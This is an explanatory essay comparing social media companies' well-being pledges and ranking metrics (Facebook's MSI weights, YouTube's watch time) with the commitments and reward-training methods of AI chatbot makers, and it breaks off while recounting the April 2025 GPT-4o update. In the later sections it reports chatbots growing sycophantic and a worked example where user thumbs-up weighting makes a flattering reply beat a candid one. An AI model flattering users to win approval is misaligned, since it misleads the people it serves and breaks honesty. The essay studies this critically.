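# What social media companies' well-being pledges predict about AI chatbot makers' commitments

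## What the platforms promised and what chatbot makers promise now

A well-being commitment is a company's public promise that its product will serve users' long-term good, even when that means they use it less. Social media companies made many of these promises in 2018, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted time on the site to be "time well spent". AI chatbot makers now make similar promises. OpenAI has written that it does not judge ChatGPT by how long people spend with it. Anthropic has written that its chatbot, Claude, should not encourage people to rely on it more than is good for them.

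The chatbot makers' own record is too short to show which of their promises will hold once keeping them means losing users or money. The platforms' record is longer, and leaks and lawsuits have exposed much of it, so outsiders can compare what the companies announced with what their staff measured and built. The platforms are an imperfect guide to chatbot makers, because a social media feed mostly shows posts by other people while a chatbot writes a fresh reply to one person, and the two industries grew up on different sources of income. But companies in both industries have promised to put users' well-being ahead of usage while still needing people to come back.

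### How a platform earns from attention

Facebook, YouTube and TikTok are free for most users, and advertisers pay for the chance to be seen. A platform's income is roughly its number of daily users, times the minutes each one stays, times the ads shown per minute, times the price of an ad. An extra minute of scrolling makes room for more ads at almost no cost to the company. According to *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), a Reuters report published by Fortune, Facebook took in $36 billion in the year to September 2017, mostly from advertising. It had a little over 2 billion monthly users, so it took in a little under $18 per user.

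Companies track this with a few standard measures. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, clicks, comments and messages sent. Daily active users are the people who use it on a given day. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. If 1,000 people install an app on Monday and 400 of them open it on Tuesday, one-day retention is 40%.

Time spent and daily active users can move in opposite directions. Someone who scrolls for three hours every Sunday spends 180 minutes a week on the app but counts as a daily active user on only one day, while someone who opens it for two minutes every day spends 14 minutes and counts on all seven. A company could therefore sincerely promise to stop trying to increase time spent and still work hard to get people to open its app every day.

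The number a company uses to measure success also shapes the product. Engineers tune the ranking system, the software that scores posts or videos and sets the order in which a user sees them, to improve that number.

### "Time well spent", from a Google slide deck to Facebook

The phrase comes from a campaign by Tristan Harris, a designer who joined Google when it bought his start-up. In 2013 Harris wrote an internal presentation called "A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention". The psychologist Paul Marsden later published the slides and a transcript as *Google’s Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*.

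Harris argued that a handful of designers at Google, Apple and Facebook were steering the attention of millions of people, and that their products exploited known human weaknesses. People are bad at guessing how long something will take, so checking a notification about one photo turns into twenty minutes on Facebook. It is hard to stop checking for unpredictable rewards, which is why pulling down to refresh an inbox resembles playing a slot machine. Fear of missing something important keeps people looking. Frictionless scrolling leaves no moment to reconsider, and stress makes all of this worse.

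The deck's argument about competition has the most bearing on later promises. Harris wrote that successful products win by exploiting these weaknesses, so "they can't remove them without sacrificing their success and growth". He called the result an arms race and a tragedy of the commons. On this view, a sincere designer or even chief executive can't do much alone, because a company that eases off loses users to its competitors. Harris told PBS, the American public broadcaster, that Facebook was probably YouTube's biggest competitor, since the two sites compete for users' time even though they do quite different things.

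Harris proposed that large companies set better standards from the top. He thought Google was well placed to do this because its main business, search, helps people finish something and get on with their lives. That was a generous view of Google, which also owned YouTube, and the same deck uses a related-video suggestion as an example of a prompt that keeps people up until three in the morning.

In a 2024 talk for Stanford eCorner, Stanford's archive of talks on entrepreneurship, Harris recalled that he sent the deck to about ten people and found 150 colleagues viewing it at once the next morning, then 450 later that day. People raised it with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, in three meetings. Harris left in 2016 to work on a non-profit initiative named Time Well Spent, according to a biography from Deutsche Telekom. By the following year he was telling audiences that, as a rule of thumb,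 they could learn a company's real goals by ignoring its mission statement and looking at what it is beholden to, according to a summary in Stanford eCorner's *An Arms Race for Your Attention* (2017).

Zuckerberg took up the phrase in January 2018. On 11 January he wrote that he was changing the goal he gave Facebook's product teams, from finding people relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions". He expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall in the short term, as the Reuters report in Fortune recounts, and thought the change would be good for users and for the business in the long term. A Facebook vice president, John Hegeman, said that advertising would carry on unaffected. (The new goal became a change to the ranking system, with results that Facebook's own staff came to dispute.)

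At the end of the month, Zuckerberg said that Facebook had cut back on viral videos and that people were spending about 50 million fewer hours a day on the site, Time reported. Spread over 1.4 billion daily active users, that is about two minutes each. The share price dropped about 4% on the news, although earnings had beaten expectations. Facebook had given up some of its users' time, but the same results showed daily active users up 14% on the year before, and the company kept reporting that figure.

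Other platforms made similar promises, mostly to help people keep track of the time they spent online. YouTube offered reminders to "take a break" in 2018, and Facebook and Instagram added dashboards showing users their activity. In March 2023, TikTok announced that accounts for under-18s would have a default daily limit of 60 minutes, which would apply unless someone changed it.

### What OpenAI promised in August 2025

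The closest chatbot equivalent to Zuckerberg's post is OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August. "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well," the company wrote. OpenAI said it would not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that it cared more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

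The next sentence of the post qualifies this by saying that OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly", which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The industry calls this retention. OpenAI gave up time spent as a measure but kept return visits, a pattern similar to Facebook's results in January 2018.

There is a fair case for tracking return visits. A tool that nobody used twice would not be very useful, and a person who gets an answer in two minutes and comes back the next day with another question is the sort of user OpenAI says it wants. But people also come back out of habit or loneliness, or because a chatbot flatters them, and a count of return visits does not show why they came back. Measuring whether people did what they came for would distinguish these cases, but OpenAI did not explain in the post how it calculates this.

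The company also denied that its interests conflicted with its users'. "Our goals are aligned with yours," it wrote, arguing that people whom ChatGPT helps will want more from it and subscribe. Zuckerberg had similarly argued that the interests of users and the business align in the long term. That may well be true much of the time. But a well-being commitment matters only when those interests conflict, and neither Zuckerberg nor the company said which would take priority then.

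Earlier in 2025 an OpenAI update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they liked to hear instead of what was true or helpful. The company reversed the update and, in the August post, said it had changed how it used feedback. It also admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Late in the year Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and that OpenAI had spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to raise engagement again without bringing back the harm. If that report is right, OpenAI was under pressure to raise engagement within months of making its promise.

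### What the behaviour documents add

OpenAI and Anthropic have also included well-being in their published statements of how their models should act. These statements give outsiders exact wording to test a product against, which nothing Facebook wrote in 2018 did.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) has a section headed "Respect real-world ties" that bars the assistant from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human ones. The assistant also may not escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user talks of giving up on friends who never understand, and the assistant should sympathise and suggest talking to them or to someone else the user trusts. A reply that people let you down and that it might be easier to focus on "what you already have here with me" counts as a violation. The section has "root" authority, the highest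 level in the document, so neither users nor businesses building on OpenAI's models can switch it off.

Another root-level section, "No other objectives", forbids the model to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI. The October list of forbidden goals does not include time spent, although OpenAI presents the list as incomplete. By March 2026, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI described the same section as a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit "and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This is the clearest sentence OpenAI has written on the subject, but the word "non-beneficial" lets OpenAI, for now, decide which time with a chatbot benefits the user.

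Anthropic's version is closer to an essay. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as what the user wants right now. Claude should avoid sycophancy, and should not foster excessive engagement or reliance when that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code and may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In an evident reference to the platforms, the document says that media built for engagement can fail people's long-term interests. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they do us good and not because we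 feel compelled.

This guidance is for the model, which is only part of a product. OpenAI says its document covers the model's behaviour but not features such as memory. A chatbot could therefore follow every line about real-world ties while a product team at the same company worked on bringing people back each morning. OpenAI also calls its document partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what its models do, and Anthropic warns that training is difficult and Claude may fall short. Anthropic adds that Claude is central to its commercial success, and Harris's rule of thumb applies to that statement as much as to Facebook's advertising.

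Two companies in this comparison offer both social media platforms and chatbots. Meta runs Facebook, Instagram and the Meta AI chatbot, and Google owns YouTube and makes Gemini. A promise either company makes about one product does not automatically cover its others.

### Four kinds of promise

The promises in both industries fall into four kinds, and it helps to keep them apart because they cost a company very different amounts.

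The most demanding kind of promise is to change how the company measures success. Zuckerberg made one when he gave his product teams a new goal, and OpenAI made one when it said it looks at whether people got what they came for. The passages on reliance and sycophancy in the behaviour documents also count, because they describe what developers intend to train a model toward. To keep such a promise, a company has to turn down changes that would have raised its numbers every time they come up, and outsiders can rarely see whether it does.

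Companies can more easily offer tools for users, such as Facebook's dashboards, YouTube's reminders and the break reminders that ChatGPT began showing in August 2025. Anyone can check that these tools exist, but their existence doesn't show that they change anything. Marketers seem to have doubted from the start that they would. MarTech's *Marketers say Time Well Spent movement isn’t influencing social media plans* reports a 2018 poll of 55 marketers, in which only 18% said the movement had influenced their social media strategy. The head of social strategy at the agency Wieden + Kennedy said he had not seen much of a shift in engagement. A poll that size proves little, but marketers had a financial stake in the answer.

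The third kind of promise is protection for minors, such as TikTok's teenage time limit. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits OpenAI to putting the safety of 13- to 17-year-olds first "even when it may conflict with other goals", an explicit ranking that the company's August post lacked. OpenAI also said it was starting to roll out a model that predicts a user's age, and that it would default to the under-18 version when unsure. Anthropic instead requires Claude.ai users to be adults, while accepting that some minors will get through. Character.AI, whose customers chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. All of these measures depend on age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking how old someone is.

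The last group of promises is to study the product's effects and disclose the results. Facebook researchers David Ginsberg and Moira Burke published a review of the evidence on social media and well-being in December 2017, a few weeks before Zuckerberg's announcement. Among chatbot makers, Anthropic has published test results on Claude's sycophancy and its handling of conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 and later released a set of tests that compare its models' behaviour with its document on how they should behave.

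None of that tells users what the company is optimising for. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, asks providers to disclose at least whether each mode of a chatbot aims at engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. It also acknowledges the objection that a model trained on what people prefer in the moment is pleasant and widely usable, while one that puts their long-term good first may strike them as preachy and drive them away. It therefore proposes leaving the default alone and prioritising long-term good in products sold for well-being. That seems sensible, but it leaves out the many people who confide in general-purpose chatbots.

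### Where the evidence about the platforms comes from

Most of what outsiders know about the platforms' side of this became public against the companies' wishes. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion and gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, US regulators and Congress in 2021. Other former employees have testified. US state attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 and TikTok in 2024, and their complaints quote internal messages and studies.

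A leaked slide shows what one team believed on one day, which may not be what executives decided. A legal complaint draws on documents that one side selected, and its claims remain allegations until a court rules on them or the company admits them. Meta and TikTok have both replied that their opponents quote selectively and leave out the companies' safety work. That reply is sometimes fair, and readers can check it by comparing the quoted passage with the full document or the later product decision, where either is public.

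## How Facebook and YouTube turned well-being aims into ranking measures

A ranking system can estimate how likely a person is to click, comment or keep watching, and engineers decide how much each of those actions should count. The system can't measure whether a post is good for the person reading it, so engineers have to express a promise about well-being in those estimates and weights before it changes what anyone sees.

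Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe these numbers, drawing on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms. At the top are a few company-wide figures, such as revenue and daily active users. Teams then have targets for the next six to twelve months, and they measure progress against a holdout group, a set of users who don't receive the new features. Before launching a change, a team usually runs an A/B test for a week or two, which gives two randomly chosen groups different versions of the product and compares what they do. Finally, the ranking formula multiplies each predicted action by a weight and adds up the results. For one user and one post, it looks something like this:

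score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2018 changed the teams' targets. What users saw depended on the weights.

### Active and passive use

A few weeks before that announcement, *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017) set out the research that Facebook was relying on. Ginsberg and Burke argued that passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts without responding, tends to leave people feeling worse, while messaging and commenting tend to help. In one experiment they cited, University of Michigan students who spent ten minutes reading Facebook were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who spent the time posting or talking to friends there. Facebook's own study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University found that people who sent or received more messages, comments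 and posts reported improvements in social support, depression and loneliness.

This conclusion suited the company because it meant that people needed to use Facebook differently, not necessarily less. The Reuters report *Facebook defends itself against critics of social media* (Ingram, 2017) described the post as Facebook's second rebuttal to its critics that week.

The studies also supported a narrower claim than "active use is good". People benefited more when they talked with close friends, and broadcasting status updates wasn't enough to produce the benefits. In one survey, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health than average, though Ginsberg and Burke noted that the causes weren't clear. A measure based on this evidence would have counted personal exchanges between friends and ignored most other activity.

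### Fewer viral videos

Facebook first targeted passive use. In the last quarter of 2017, it showed fewer viral videos, which cut time on the site by 50 million hours a day. Zuckerberg said this was 5% of the total, according to Shinal's CNBC report *Mark Zuckerberg*. That figure implies that people had been spending about a billion hours a day on the site. The new ranking measure came later and played no part in the cut.

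Facebook's business kept growing after the cut in time spent. Quarterly revenue, nearly all of it from advertising, rose 47% from a year earlier to $12.97 billion. Earnings per share rose from $1.21 to $1.44 despite a large one-off tax charge. Facebook could clearly afford the lost hours, but one quarter is too short to show their eventual financial effect.

It is less clear how much of the drop was a sacrifice. Nieman Lab's *Is Facebook celebrating time better spent, or time spent elsewhere?* (2018) pointed out that the measurement firms Nielsen and Comscore had both found Americans were spending fewer minutes on the site, and that Facebook had just lost daily users in North America for the first time. The analyst Brian Wieser told Bloomberg that one could argue the company was responding to a decline it had already observed.

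### How a comment came to be worth 30 points

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran Facebook's News Feed, explained the new ranking to the public. Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article or video "prompting lots of discussion", a description that could also fit an argument. Facebook would also prioritize posts from friends and family over public content.

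Facebook's staff built the ranking measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, in a little over a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report based on Haugen's documents, describes how they chose the weight for each kind of interaction. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of response.

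For the first half of 2018, Facebook gave 1 point for a like and 5 for an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" or a reshare with no added text. It gave 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. For a comment, "significant" meant little more than having at least five different words. Facebook could then adjust the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

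Suppose a woman posts on Facebook that her father is home from hospital, and her friends respond warmly. Meanwhile, strangers are fighting over a post about immigration. The counts below are invented, and interactions between friends get full weight.

| Action | Points each | Friend's news | Disputed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 likes = 60 | 20 likes = 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 "love" = 50 | 60 "angry" = 300 |
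| Reshares without text | 5 | none | 20 reshares = 100 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 comments = 120 | 50 comments = 1,500 |
| Total before adjustment | | 230 | 1,920 |
| Closeness multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
| MSI score | | **230** | **576** |

The argument scores much higher, even after losing 70% of its points because the people in it are strangers. A five-word insult from one stranger to another gets 9 points, the same as nine likes from friends. The real ranking system predicts these actions separately for each viewer and uses many other signals, so actual scores would differ. But the points did not depend on whether a comment was kind or cruel.

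The choice of weights left out much of the original aim. The research was about how people feel after personal contact with close friends. The survey asked people which responses they found meaningful, and Jenna Burrell of the non-profit Data & Society told CNN that it did not appear to ask about the content of posts or comments. The experiments with extra likes and comments measured how much more people would post, which is a form of engagement.

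Facebook only partly followed its own survey. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and the closeness multipliers reflect this. Many respondents also put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a bare reshare counted as much as five likes, and a reshare with a few words added counted as much as thirty.

A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that a "significant amount of internal and external research" had led to MSI, and that the company had tested three versions before launch. She said MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking system had already used likes, comments and shares.

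### What MSI did for well-being and for growth

In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 users to check whether the change made people better off. Cunningham and colleagues report that it found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group held back from it for six months. In another test that year, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. But surveys that summer found that many users thought the quality of their feeds had fallen.

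A null result like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because changes to ranking typically move broad measures like well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which only a very large experiment can detect. And if a change leads publishers to write angrier articles, people in both the treatment and control groups may read them, so comparing the groups would miss the harm. Still, Zuckerberg had presented the change as good for people, and Facebook's test found no sign that it improved their well-being.

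The results for usage were better. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that in tests in August 2018 the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz describes a later internal note that credits MSI with raising revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds in 2018.

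Growth had been part of the plan. According to Hagey and Horwitz, comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then gave a business reason, that people "will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

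Both motives were probably real, and for a while they favored the same changes, but Facebook's response when they conflicted is more informative. In April 2018, three months after the announcement, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. They proposed to make up the loss by putting more recommended video into people's feeds, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and video, as Metz reports. Facebook had just told the public that this kind of viewing was worse for them. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

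### What staff found about outrage

Publishers complained first. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that the new ranking was rewarding BuzzFeed's most divisive work. A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while videos and articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

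BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had an interest in complaining. But that November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the pattern was similar for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher compared the ranking to feeding users fast food, because the long-term harm would outweigh the short-term benefit.

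Political parties adapted as well. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one party in Poland estimated the change had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they may have wanted to blame the algorithm for their own negativity. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied more generally that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

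Facebook's researchers, using the company's own data, wrote in internal memos seen by Hagey and Horwitz that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". The benefit Zuckerberg had described was partly real, since users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and those posts were also more trustworthy. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the harm from the weight on reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

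### Which fixes Facebook accepted

Staff proposed several fixes. One was to reduce "downstream MSI", a part of the score that favoured a post if the software expected it to attract comments and shares as it was repeatedly reshared. Early tests showed that doing this for posts about politics and health cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Its integrity team, which worked on content quality, then asked to apply the change more widely.

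Zuckerberg was unwilling to go that far. Anna Stepanov, who had briefed him, told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for users' well-being. Two years later, a change that reduced false and divisive content could launch only if it did not materially lower MSI. Hagey and Horwitz describe Zuckerberg as objecting to a loss of engagement, which Facebook by then measured with MSI. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

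The emoji weights took nearly as long. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a *Washington Post* investigation, traced the changes:

- In 2018 Facebook cut all five emoji reactions from 5 points to 4.
- In 2019 its data scientists found that "angry" reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Staff twice proposed giving the reaction a lower value, and both times the weights stayed as they were.
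- In 2020, after more research found that people disliked receiving "angry" reactions, Facebook cut all the reactions to 1.5 points. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2.

After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and the company's data scientists found no effect on how active users were. Facebook had put off the change for more than a year. Staff had also consulted the communications department on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

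Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the *Post* had overstated the role of anger, since the extra weight applied to every new reaction. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, which at 5 points each would have come to about 2 billion points for anger and 55 billion for love. Across the whole site, "angry" was a small part of the score, which partly supports the objection. But angry clicks were concentrated on the worst posts, and a long angry comment counted six times as much as an angry emoji.

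Other weights had little to do with well-being. Facebook gave very high weights to features it wanted people to adopt. Live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts until the company capped the multiplier at 60 after the Capitol riot in January 2021. A post's total score also had no ceiling. The average post scored a few hundred, but a small number reached as much as a billion, so a post Facebook considered harmful could still appear at the top of the feed after the company halved its score.

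### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube had changed its measure in 2012. Until then its recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails. YouTube said in a blog post that it would now favour videos that lengthened a person's whole viewing session, including whatever they watched next. The company took more viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also said that more viewing would bring video makers more revenue.

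The change immediately cut views by 20%. But longer viewing left more room for ads, so the new measure was closer to both what the business needed and what viewers wanted.

That autumn, Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his deputies set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, Efrati reported in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. This was about ten times the existing level and a fifth of all the time people spent watching television. According to MediaPost, Susan Wojcicki, who took over in 2014, later wrote that "such a clear and measurable objective would energize people".

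YouTube met the target on time. Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering, announced the result in *You know what's cool?* and wrote that the billion hours represented "the enjoyment of the fantastically diverse videos that creative people make". In 2021 he qualified this view in an explanation of how YouTube recommends videos. He admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. "Not all watchtime is equal," he wrote, and the company did not want people to regret the time they had spent.

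### Did surveys restrain watch time?

A YouTube spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the recommendation system had focused on "satisfaction" since 2016, using surveys, likes, dislikes and shares (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*). People familiar with the company's plans also described two newer internal measures. One was the total time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which YouTube had not finished defining.

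By 2021 the company had settled on what it called "valued watchtime". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and only videos that they give four or five stars count. Most people never see a survey for most videos, so YouTube trained a model to predict the answers they would have given. A simplified version of the measure would be:

valued minutes = expected minutes watched × chance of a four- or five-star rating

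A 40-minute video that 30% of viewers would rate highly scores 12 (40 × 0.3), while a 10-minute video that 90% would rate highly scores 9 (10 × 0.9). The long video ranks higher even though most of its viewers would not rate it highly. If only 10% would rate the long video highly, it would score 4 and rank below the short one. A measure like this lowers the ranking of videos that hardly anyone values, but still favors longer videos among the rest.

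The ratings also have weaknesses. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Fans rate their favourites highly whatever the content, and the Stanford researcher Becca Lewis found more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on recent videos from a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. YouTube accepts that satisfaction is not enough for news. It says a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. Since 2019 it has used human reviewers' judgments to hold such material back, reducing US viewing of it from recommendations outside people's subscriptions by 70%.

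The reviewers' judgments do restrain YouTube, because they can override both watch time and surveys. But YouTube hasn't reported any lasting loss from this. The company argues that it loses money when people watch such videos, because many advertisers opt out of appearing beside them. When it pushed down trashy and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. Goodrow concluded that "Responsibility is good for business." Several platforms at the workshop had similarly found that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Surveys can therefore serve a growth target, because dissatisfied people eventually leave.

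A more recent account of the software supports this reading. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that Google put into use across YouTube. Its main objective is the satisfaction a viewer accumulates from watching over time, and other objectives act as constraints that must stay above a minimum. For each video, the system calculates:

score = chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving the page) × lift

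Lift is the satisfaction the system predicts for a viewer from now on if they click the video, minus what it predicts if they leave the page. Leaving doesn't count as zero, because the viewer may return later through another part of YouTube. This is a considerable improvement on maximising minutes watched, because a video that put people off coming back could have a negative lift and rank at the bottom.

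But the system counts an evening with friends only through the viewing that follows it. It adds up satisfaction over many videos, so someone who watches more adds more to the total, as long as an ordinary video scores above zero. In live A/B tests, two successive versions of the system raised the satisfaction measure by 0.21% and 0.66%.

This evidence suggests that the surveys changed the kind of viewing time YouTube sought more than the amount. Goodrow defended the billion-hour goal before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, and an AFP report in Dawn quotes him saying that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time". His statement fits the objective that Wu and colleagues describe, but it is harder to reconcile with the four years the company had spent working towards a target stated in hours.

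### What the two companies rank for in 2025 and 2026

YouTube still describes its aim in terms of satisfaction. Its current guidance for creators lists two goals for the recommendation system: helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. In 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, YouTube's Beaupré said the company wanted to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Clicks and watch time remain important signals.

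Meta now talks to investors mainly about usage. Meta's *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026) reported that better ranking in the last quarter of 2025 had raised views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7%, and that time spent on video in the United States had grown by more than 10% in a year. Eight years after Zuckerberg had described a cut in viral video as a success, the company was presenting these increases as a success.

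The July results were similar. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, said time spent on Instagram had grown by more than 10% in a year and time spent on Facebook video by 9%. She credited one new ranking model with a 0.15% rise in Instagram sessions and a particularly strong effect on reshares and time spent, which she called "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". Facebook's researchers had warned about reshares in 2019, and Zuckerberg had said he expected time spent to fall.

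The contrast between the companies may be smaller than it sounds, because earnings calls naturally focus on growth and YouTube wrote its guidance for creators. Meta also told investors about new tools that let people say what they want to see, including "Shape Your Feed" on Facebook. The early result Li reported for that tool was retention of over 80% among people who engaged with it.

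## How chatbot makers measure success and train their models on it

Facebook and YouTube rank posts and videos, whereas a chatbot developer trains its model to write what the developer considers good replies, based partly on users' reactions to earlier ones. OpenAI's promise to care about whether people got what they came for therefore depends on which reactions it collects and how much weight it gives each one in training.

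### From a reaction to a habit

A language model first learns to continue text, and developers then show it examples of good replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the developer's software scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

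Some of the feedback used to train chatbots comes from paid annotators, who compare two replies and pick the better one. The rest comes from users who tap a thumbs-up or a heart. Both usually judge a reply before anyone has seen the results of following it. The users who react are also a small and unusual group. Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart, often as people were ending a conversation.

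No one could rate every reply that training produces, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgments. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They use a standard formula for comparisons:

chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

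If the reward model scores two replies equally, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A reply that scores 0.4 higher than the other has about a 60% chance. So if annotators pick the more flattering reply six times out of ten, the reward model learns to score it about 0.4 higher, whatever their reasons for picking it.

A reward model also learns whatever tends to accompany approval. Han and colleagues built one to predict when users would give a reply a heart. It sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. It also seemed poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

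Reinforcement learning then favours any reply that scores well, even by accident. When Meta tested the twelfth version of its character model, the reward model preferred the new replies to the old ones 70.7% of the time on user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in the live test, use fell by 2.9% among people who chatted at all. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model too hard on the score, and capped the preference rate at 65% for later versions. Meta caught this error because engagement fell. If the model had drifted towards replies that people enjoyed and later regretted, engagement might have risen, and the same check would have missed the problem.

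The last step before release is usually an A/B test. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users. Meta's tests ran for seven days, which is long enough to learn whether people like a new model but too short to tell if they have stopped calling their friends.

### How a thumbs-up can change the winner

Suppose a man who has saved three months' rent asks a chatbot whether he should quit his job to open a food truck. In reply A, the chatbot says it likes the idea but warns him that three months' rent is not much, and suggests trying it at weekends first. In reply B, it calls the plan inspiring and tells him to trust himself. The numbers below are invented.

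| | Reply A (candid) | Reply B (flattering) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Predicted chance of a thumbs-up | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Total with quality alone | **0.80** | 0.65 |
| Total with 20% weight on thumbs-up | **0.74** | 0.69 |
| Total with 40% weight on thumbs-up | 0.68 | **0.73** |

In the last row, Reply A scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68, and Reply B scores 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.73. The replies tie when the thumbs-up signal has 30% of the weight. Above 30%, Reply B, the flattering one, scores higher.

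The developer in this example added a signal that is often useful, without deciding to reward flattery. The quality score, which had been holding flattery back, still rates the candid reply higher by the same margin but now carries less weight. Training repeats the comparison over a huge number of prompts, so a small advantage for flattery can teach the model to flatter habitually.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

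OpenAI's account of its best-known failure follows this pattern. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

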